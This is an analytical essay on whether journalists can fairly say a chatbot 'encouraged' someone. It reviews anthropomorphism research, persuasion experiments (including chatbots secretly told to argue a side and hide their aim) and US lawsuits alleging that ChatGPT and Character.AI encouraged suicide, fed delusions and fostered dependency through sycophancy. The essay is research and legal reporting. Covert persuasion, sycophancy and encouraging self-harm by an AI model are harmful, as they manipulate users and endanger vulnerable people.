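In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) argue that human-like features can lead people to trust a chatbot and become attached to it, and then to reveal private information or rely on it too much. They focus mainly on design features, such as a name, a voice or a typing icon. A journalist's choice of verb is a different kind of cue, so evidence about design features may not apply to it.

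People do not always trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand another person's point of view) predicted both how human a model seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust, but not how human the model seemed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that human-like design made AI seem more human, but its effects on trust and engagement varied around the world.

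Some human terms may be riskier to use for chatbots than others. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. The study cannot show that these beliefs caused people to take the advice. If they did, "The chatbot knew her bakery would work" would be a riskier sentence than "The chatbot was excited for her", although the second sounds more human.

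Experiments on how AI is described give the objection less support. Inie and Bender recommend changing how we talk about AI, but in a 2024 experiment they worked on, human-like wording had no overall effect on people's trust in AI systems. Hou and colleagues, citing this experiment, note that the effect may still depend on the technology and the words used.

### Rewriting the sentence about Maya

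The original sentence is "The chatbot encouraged Maya to resign." A version about word probabilities might be:

"Given the text so far, each token of the reply had a certain probability, and the software drew those tokens."

This sentence attributes no aims or feelings to anything, and it gives the reader useful information about how the reply was produced. With the actual numbers, we could work out how often Maya would have received the same words. But the sentence would be equally true if the reply had been "Keep your job" or a recipe for bread. A writer could fix this by quoting the reply, but readers would then have to notice for themselves that it urged her to resign. The sentence also leaves out Maya and the company, so it doesn't address the worry about blame.

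The second rewrite is:

"The company's product produced text urging her to resign, and she became more likely to do so."

This version mentions the company, the message and the change in Maya. "Urging" is still a word we use for people, but here it describes the text. The sentence loses some information, because "product" and "text" could refer to an advertisement on a bus, whereas "chatbot" suggests that Maya had been exchanging messages with it. The word "and" also leaves open whether the text caused the change.

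This version also claims more than a transcript can show, since it is false if Maya had already made up her mind.

| What a reader learns | "The chatbot encouraged Maya" | Word probabilities | "The company's product produced text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the words urged her to resign | Yes | No | Yes |
| That she became more likely to resign | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| How the software produced the words | No | Partly | No |
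| That a company was involved | No | No | Yes |
| That she was using a chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| That something wanted her to resign | Some readers may infer it | No | Probably not |

A fuller version would be "When Maya asked about her bakery, the company's chatbot produced a reply urging her to resign, which made her more likely to do it." That is accurate if we have evidence of the effect, but too long to repeat every time.

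The first rewrite leaves out Maya, which matters most when researchers want to study harm. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) deliberately treat a system's outputs as speech acts in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They classify some outputs as stereotyping or demeaning a social group, and treat the effects on people's beliefs and feelings separately. A researcher could then count demeaning replies and ask whether they hurt anyone, but could not tell which replies to count from a list of token probabilities.

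Critics of human-like AI also find these verbs hard to avoid. Public Citizen's report repeats British prosecutors' allegation that a chatbot had been "encouraging" a 19-year-old who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he told the chatbot that this was his purpose, it replied, "that's very wise". It is hard to explain to readers in mechanical terms what was wrong with that reply.

Learning how a system works does not necessarily make it seem less human. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which students attended week-long workshops on programming conversational AI. Afterwards, the students thought Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less human.

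### How people hear chatbots

If people automatically treated a chatbot as a person, describing it with one more human verb might make little difference. Some older experiments suggest they do treat computers this way. Clifford Nass and colleagues had people use a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different computer or a paper questionnaire, as if they were being polite to the computer they were rating.

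People seem to be more discriminating about what a machine means. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, recorded the brain activity of 59 Mandarin speakers as they read short exchanges. In one, a person writes "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the answer "You ate so healthily!" Both groups read the same answers, but the researchers told 30 participants that a person had written them and the other 29 that an AI companion had.

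Afterwards, the participants explained the answers that did not fit. Those who believed an AI had written the answers put about 39% of the ironic ones down to misunderstanding, compared with about 15% among those who believed in a human author. They called about 55% of the ironic answers irony, compared with about 70% in the other group. When participants did take an answer as ironic, the two groups were about equally likely to consider it sarcasm rather than humor.

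The brain recordings also differed between the two groups. Ironic answers usually produce a larger P600 than literal ones. The P600 is an electrical response that starts about half a second after the key word, and researchers associate it with working out that a speaker did not mean the words literally. The difference was 0.62 microvolts in the human group and 0.35 in the AI group. An earlier response, associated with noticing that the words don't fit, showed a similar gap. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a "partial" intentional stance towards AI, using Dennett's term for explaining behavior by beliefs and aims.

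The brain evidence is harder to interpret than the participants' answers. Rao and colleagues take the smaller P600 effect in the AI group as a sign that people attributed less intention to the AI. But within that group, the effect was also smaller in people who considered AI more sincere and trustworthy, and the researchers suggest that trust made irony easier for them to understand. A smaller effect could therefore mean that people searched less for an intention or that they found one more easily. The participants also read scripted exchanges instead of chatting, and the study did not measure participants' familiarity with AI.

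Still, the participants' answers suggest that people don't automatically interpret a chatbot's words as they would a person's, so a human verb won't make every reader imagine a full human mind. But the participants saw deliberate irony in more than half of the AI's ironic answers, so a writer can't assume that everyone will treat "the chatbot meant it" as a figure of speech.

### Matching the verb to the evidence

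A reasonable rule is to apply a verb to a chatbot only if we have evidence for everything readers will ordinarily take the verb to imply. If we have evidence for only part of that, we should choose a weaker verb or say which part we mean.

| Verb | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "replied", "said" | The transcript |
| "urged", "encouraged" (what the words did) | The transcript, read as an ordinary reader would understand it |
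| "influenced", "made her more likely to" | A comparison with what she would have done without the reply |
| "persuaded" | Evidence that the reply changed her mind, and of an aim if readers will infer one |
| "is designed to persuade" | The developers' training methods, instructions and goals |
| "tried to", "wanted", "deceived" | Evidence of an aim, such as replies that change when the outcome is already certain |
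| "promised", "apologized" (as a person does) | Someone who takes responsibility for the words |

"Encouraged" needs the most care because readers may take it in more than one sense. If we have only the transcript, we can make the reply the subject and write "The reply encouraged Maya to resign, whether or not it affected her decision". People already call letters and school reports encouraging without supposing that these documents want anything.

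## What experiments show about chatbots' effects on people

Nobody can observe what Maya would have done without the chatbot's reply, because she read it. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by having some people talk to a chatbot and others not, then comparing the two groups' answers.

The difference estimates the average causal effect, which is the mean outcome with the chatbot minus the mean outcome without it. For each person, let Y(1) be the answer they would give after the chat and Y(0) the answer they would give without it. Then

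average causal effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0),

where both means cover everyone in the study.

Suppose 2,000 people who are thinking of leaving their jobs take part in an experiment. For each person, a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether they discuss the decision with a chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how likely they are to resign. If those who used the chatbot average 56 and the others average 50, the estimated effect is 6 points. If people had chosen for themselves whether to use the chatbot, those keenest to leave might have been the most likely to consult it, and their ratings would have been higher anyway. The coin toss doesn't depend on keenness, savings or anything else about them, so these differences tend to even out between large groups.

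An average shift of 6 points could mean that everybody moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. The measured effect also depends on what the control group did. In several experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, so the results show the effect of a persuasive conversation, which may differ from the effect of using a chatbot at all.

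Random assignment can give good evidence that a chatbot encouraged people in the effect sense, but it gives no evidence about intention. A researcher could replace the chatbot with a photograph of a bakery and calculate the effect in the same way. If the photograph also had a 6-point effect, that would not be evidence that it intended people to resign.

### Conversation and fixed text

In their 2025 experiments on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a conversation is more persuasive than a fixed text. People rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the model GPT-4.5, while others discussed the issue with it. According to the accepted manuscript, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more, making it 52% more persuasive. With GPT-4o, an earlier model,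 the advantage was 41%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

These results don't show that the back-and-forth made the conversations more persuasive. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence in its arguments, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Across the strategies they tried, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A better test of the effect of conversation would give each reader a transcript of somebody else's chat, which would contain as much information but address the other person's objections.

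Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the argument to the listener in advance helped only a little, adding about 0.4 points on average. They gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on such details along with facts like age and political party.

### Chatbots and human persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared language models with people as persuaders. They found almost no difference, with an average Hedges' *g* of 0.02. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference is half a point in the models' favor. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09,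 so the data are compatible with a small advantage for either side.

A *g* of 0.02 measures the difference between the effects of models and human persuaders, so the models may still have changed opinions. If a model and a person each move opinions by 10 points, the difference is zero.

More recent experiments found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

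The human persuaders included ordinary members of an online panel, the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, and the best of them could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
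|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded people more. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones did.

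These findings help to explain why Hölbling and colleagues found so little difference. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the twelve comparisons they combined used single written messages. In five of those seven, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote messages of fewer than 200 words, so the models could not deliver far more information than people did. But the other five comparisons came from conversations, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The 2026 experiments also used stronger models and told them to argue in the way that earlier research had found most persuasive. The twelve results also varied much more than chance would explain, so an average near zero may hide cases in which the models did better or worse than people.

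The debaters intended to change people's minds. An AI writing at their pace was equally persuasive, so the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether the persuader intended it. These experiments also cannot show whether it matters that a persuader is human, because the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. "The AI persuaded them" is therefore a fair description of the average result on the day, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that people stayed persuaded.

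### Changing minds and getting people to act

Moving a slider requires no sacrifice, unlike giving up a job as Maya did. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

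Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, compared AI's effects on people's opinions with its effects on their actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, they used AI models to try to get participants to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

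The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

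These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't rule out that people whose minds changed were more likely to sign than others. They are also very imprecise. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.5.

Giving people information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already supported it.

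This fits the difference between persuading and encouraging, since people who already support a petition may need only encouragement to sign it. If Maya already believed in her bakery, "Go for it" could have got her to resign without changing her opinion. An experiment that measured only her opinion would have missed the effect. Conversely, a large change of opinion in such an experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot would get people to leave their jobs, which is also a much bigger step than signing a petition.

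### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may never give it a chance to persuade them about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

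| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation during the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly instructed to argue against the person's view | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| One open conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly persuasive |

The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against basic income with people who supported it and for it with people who opposed it. When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally.

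After eight weeks, people in the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for, compared with the other two groups before their final conversations. That is about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.069 standard deviations. One open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument changed the result by 1 percentage point, and one open conversation changed it by 21 points.

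#### The effect on people who saw the argument

The effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economic news story and a list of suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention.

If the other 40% were unaffected, we can work out the average effect on those who saw a mention. Call it *e*. Then

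0.034 = 0.60 × *e* + 0.40 × 0,

so *e* = 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Dividing the top of the confidence interval in the same way gives at most about 0.115. These figures are for a person who saw one or more mentions over the eight weeks, not for each mention. The calculation would be wrong if the hidden instruction had also changed replies that never mentioned basic income, and those replies had affected people's views.

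Velez and colleagues make a stricter calculation, because a mention is not always an argument and the chatbot often hedged, especially when it was supposed to oppose basic income. Being in the stealth group made a person 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot really argued its assigned side. Using this figure instead of 60%, they estimate an effect of 0.068.

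Both estimates are less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so the rarity of the argument explains only a small part of the gap. The argument also did little to persuade the people who encountered it. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would offer the chatbot many openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people likely to offer few, but their views did not change more.

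Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since a hidden aim can evidently have a substantial effect when the conversation is about the relevant subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to present social media as good for mental health, and the researchers paid people to discuss social media with it. Compared with people whose chatbot had instructions to be balanced, they moved 0.17 standard deviations towards the chatbot's position. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

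The timing of the surveys also exaggerates the contrast between 0.034 and 0.36. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. In the 24 hours before the final survey, some participants had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to make its argument. Among them, the estimated effect per person who encountered the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Membership in this subgroup depended on how people used the platform, so its members could differ from the other participants in other ways. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown whether the open conversation's effect lasted, but they dropped it because the stealth effect was so small.

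People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to think that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation raised this suspicion by 1.55 standard deviations but still changed far more minds.

These results are reassuring about a company that secretly adds a political aim to its chatbot's instructions, at least if it is as cautious as these researchers were. They are less reassuring about Maya, because she brought up her bakery herself and her chatbot did not have to wait for the subject to arise.

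### Telling people the chatbot's purpose

Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you might make you harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 60 policies before and after chatting with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They told the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence and to hide its aim, using an instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

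The chatbot was the same for everyone, and the researchers varied only what people saw around the chat window.

| Group | What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| No label | The chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card before the chat and a banner during it, identifying their partner as an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| AI label and purpose | A similar card and banner, with the chatbot's aim and instructions added | 6.3 points |

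The last column compares people's opinions before and after the chat. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so none of the three figures is the average causal effect of talking to it. The experiment does measure the average causal effect of each disclosure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's main analysis, the AI label made almost no difference (0.06 points). Disclosing the purpose as well reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone.

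The label probably made no difference because it told people nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. People who knew this still moved by about 13 points, so the chatbot did not need to pass for a human to persuade them. But they might still have taken it for a speaker that has aims and means what it says.

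#### Whose purpose the card disclosed

The card that disclosed the purpose stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and that its goal "is to make you support the following position". It also quoted some of the instructions and warned that the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim.

This wording doesn't make clear whose purpose people were reacting to. "Its goal" attributes a purpose to the chatbot, but "instructed" implies that someone else gave it that purpose, and participants already knew that a campaign was involved. On McKenna's view of AI as a persuasive technology, the campaign was the persuader and the card revealed the campaign's intention. Someone who thinks chatbots can have intentions could say the card revealed the chatbot's intention too.

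Participants seem to have reacted to both. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who also learned the purpose rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They reported silently arguing more with the chatbot's points and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier.

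The drop in persuasion does not show that people saw the chatbot as a speaker with intentions. It is sensible to discount any source you know to be one-sided, whether or not it has a mind. If Maya learned that a website listed only successful bakeries, she would trust its success rate less without thinking the website was trying to deceive her.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving groups different cards. One card could mention only the campaign's aim, and another could say that the chatbot tends to argue for the policy although nobody told it to. If the second card reduced persuasion as much as the first, people would be reacting to the one-sidedness rather than to anyone's intention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card combined the purpose, the method and the concealment, so their experiment cannot show which mattered.

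The result suggests that hiding the chatbot's purpose was useful to the campaign, since the chatbot was much more persuasive when that purpose stayed hidden. But people who knew the purpose still moved by 6.3 points, so the chatbot's persuasion, unlike the handkerchief trick in Grice's example, did not depend entirely on secrecy.

The result might not be exactly the same elsewhere. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and participants had to chat for at least two rounds. Outside an experiment, people who read such a card might close the window, which would reduce persuasion further. They might also get used to the card and stop paying attention to it.

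#### What people take the chatbot to be

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most persuasion experiments do not measure whether participants see the chatbot as having intentions. One participant may take a reply for expert advice while another takes the same reply for a company's script, and an average effect combines their reactions.

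Wardle and colleagues also looked at transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted its arguments because they thought it was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," much as someone might criticize a gullible friend. Treating a chatbot as human-like can therefore make people less open to its arguments as well as more open to them.

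### What chatbots do without instructions to persuade

Maya's chatbot had no instruction to persuade her. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines how chatbots write without such an instruction. The researchers took questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult topics, and had language models play both the user and the chatbot in 6,000 conversations. In some, they told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, and in the others they gave it only minimal instructions.

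Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. Of 7,657 replies by chatbots with minimal instructions, all but three contained at least one. The most common technique, "logical appeal", appeared in 69% of replies. "Encouragement" appeared in 20% of replies overall and in 53% of those about mental health. The researchers also checked 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, and 63% contained at least one technique.

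The finding that nearly every reply contains a persuasive technique is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any helpful answer gives reasons, and reasons can count as a logical appeal. If Maya asked how to store flour and the chatbot explained why a dry cupboard is best, the audit might well count that reply. The simulated users also had no real opinions or jobs to change. The audit therefore measures persuasion and encouragement in something like the content sense, and Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive.

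The models gave plenty of reasons under both kinds of instruction, but when the researchers told them to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77% of replies. "Framing" (presenting an issue in a particular light) rose by 18 percentage points, and replies that invited users to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%.

The control group in Velez and colleagues' experiment also shows how a chatbot behaves by default, this time with real users. Only 0.9% of people with the ordinary chatbot had a conversation in which it argued against their view on basic income, compared with 44% of the stealth group, so the hidden instruction caused almost all the arguing on that topic. Encouragement in conversations about personal troubles seems different, because the models in the audit often gave it without being told to persuade.

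An experiment on a case like Maya's would therefore have to use a chatbot with its normal settings. Researchers could recruit people who are deciding whether to leave their jobs and randomly assign them to discuss the decision with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot told to persuade them to leave, or with no chatbot. Six months later, they would count how many people in each group had resigned. The difference between the ordinary chatbot group and the group with no chatbot would be the effect of the chatbot's default behavior, and the difference between the two chatbot groups would be the effect of the instruction to persuade.

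## Responsibility when a chatbot is said to have encouraged harm

An experiment on people who are thinking of leaving their jobs could show that a chatbot makes resignations more common. A court has the harder task of deciding whether a chatbot's replies led to what one particular person did, and whether anyone is legally liable for it. Dozens of lawsuits in American courts now raise this question about suicides, delusions and violence. Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the complaints, which set out what the plaintiffs hope to prove. Judges have so far ruled mainly on whether and how the cases can proceed.

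### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it before he died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among her claims.

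The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive its output. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features. The court accepted that the company could rely on its users' free speech rights, but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was protected speech.

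In May 2025, that ruling let much of the case go ahead. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, which left that question undecided.

In this ruling, "speech" is a legal category that does not require a speech act. American law protects video games as speech, even though people do not generally think of a video game as advising its players. The company's argument also concerned what users have a right to receive, which does not depend on whether the chatbot intends anything.

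### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases joined to it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their main allegations, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, are that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims. Four concern defective design and missing warnings, under both strict product liability and negligence. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which is a claim Adam could have brought himself had he lived.

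Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the suit also alleges OpenAI had technology that could cut off conversations about self-harm and chose not to use it for that purpose. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around the safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. No trial has tested the suit's allegations or OpenAI's response.

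In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others and paused them all until a single judge could take charge. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order covers only how the cases are managed and makes no findings about what happened to anyone. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion described eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

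In that motion, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency, citing its human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep chatting, round-the-clock availability and a memory that stores intimate details. These complaints concern what the company built and sold, and a jury could uphold them without deciding whether ChatGPT meant anything.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases, and in August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

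### Other suits in 2026

Two separate suits concern the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit while the other continued in state court. In part of his reasoning, reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that whether the model "encourages" delusions and harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death may be a different question from whether it encourages delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. He left both questions for trial, but his wording treats "encourages" as something that could be true of a model and distinguishes it from causing a death.

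In October, Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. The family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT led Mathias "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that left him in despair. The lawyers filed two more suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are now recovering and say that months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis. In July, a man with bipolar disorder claimed that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

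Eight states sued OpenAI in the same week as Habib, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. That charge is about OpenAI's own public statements, so the states do not have to show that ChatGPT told anyone anything. They may not have to prove what caused any particular death, either.

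A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the court the First Amendment does not protect the company.

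### From an average to one person

Even if researchers proved that a chatbot makes some harm more common, that would not show that it caused the harm to a particular user, because some users would have come to harm anyway.

Epidemiologists have a formula for this problem. Let RR, the relative risk, be how many times likelier the harm is with the exposure than without it. If 20 people in 10,000 come to harm without the chatbot and 30 in 10,000 with it, RR is 30/20, or 1.5. Ten of the 30 cases among users are extra. As a share of all the users' cases, that is

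excess fraction = (RR − 1)/RR = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

If we know only that someone used the chatbot and came to harm, one third is a reasonable first estimate of the probability that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. Plaintiffs in civil cases usually have to show that their account is more likely than not, and the excess fraction is above one half only when RR is above 2.

This use of the formula assumes that RR measures the effect of the chatbot and not some other difference between users and non-users. It also assumes that the person is like the people in the study. An RR from adults who chat for ten minutes a week is weak evidence about the effect on a teenager who chats for hours every night.

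The formula also assumes that the chatbot never prevents harm. Suppose it saves 5 of the 20 people who would otherwise have come to harm, and harms 15 who would have been fine. There are still 30 cases among users and RR is still 1.5, but the chatbot caused 15 of the 30 cases, which is half, while the formula gives a third. The excess fraction is also too low if the chatbot brings forward harm that would have happened later anyway.

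Nobody appears to have published an RR of this kind for chatbots and suicide or psychosis. The persuasion experiments measured opinions, donations and signatures, and no researcher could ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot that might endanger them. Population statistics will not fill the gap quickly. Gyges notes in *AI and Suicide* that figures on suicide generally become widely available only after two years or more.

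Courts can decide a case without knowing how much chatbots raise the risk of harm on average. If a mechanic leaves a wheel loose and it comes off on the motorway, the court doesn't need to know how much loose wheels raise the accident rate, because the evidence shows how this accident happened. Gyges makes a similar argument about Adam Raine, saying that ChatGPT's help was so specific to Adam's situation that no book could have supplied it, and that he would probably have survived without it. This argument relies on published accounts of the conversations, which the court has yet to examine. Gyges is less confident about Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents are also suing, and thinks it is hard to say whether he would have died without the chatbot. An average would not show this difference between the two cases.

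### People already in distress

The sceptics' best argument is that chatbot users could have a higher suicide rate than other people even if chatbots caused no suicides. As Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out, people in distress look for someone to talk to and often turn to a chatbot.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 20,000 are in distress. Half of the distressed people use a chatbot, and so do 30,000 of the other 80,000. The chatbot harms nobody, but 24 distressed people come to harm for other reasons, 12 of them users and 12 non-users. The rate of harm is 12 in 40,000 among users and 12 in 60,000 among non-users. The relative risk (RR) is therefore 1.5, and anyone who applied the formula (RR − 1)/RR would attribute a third of the users' cases to the chatbot, although it caused none.

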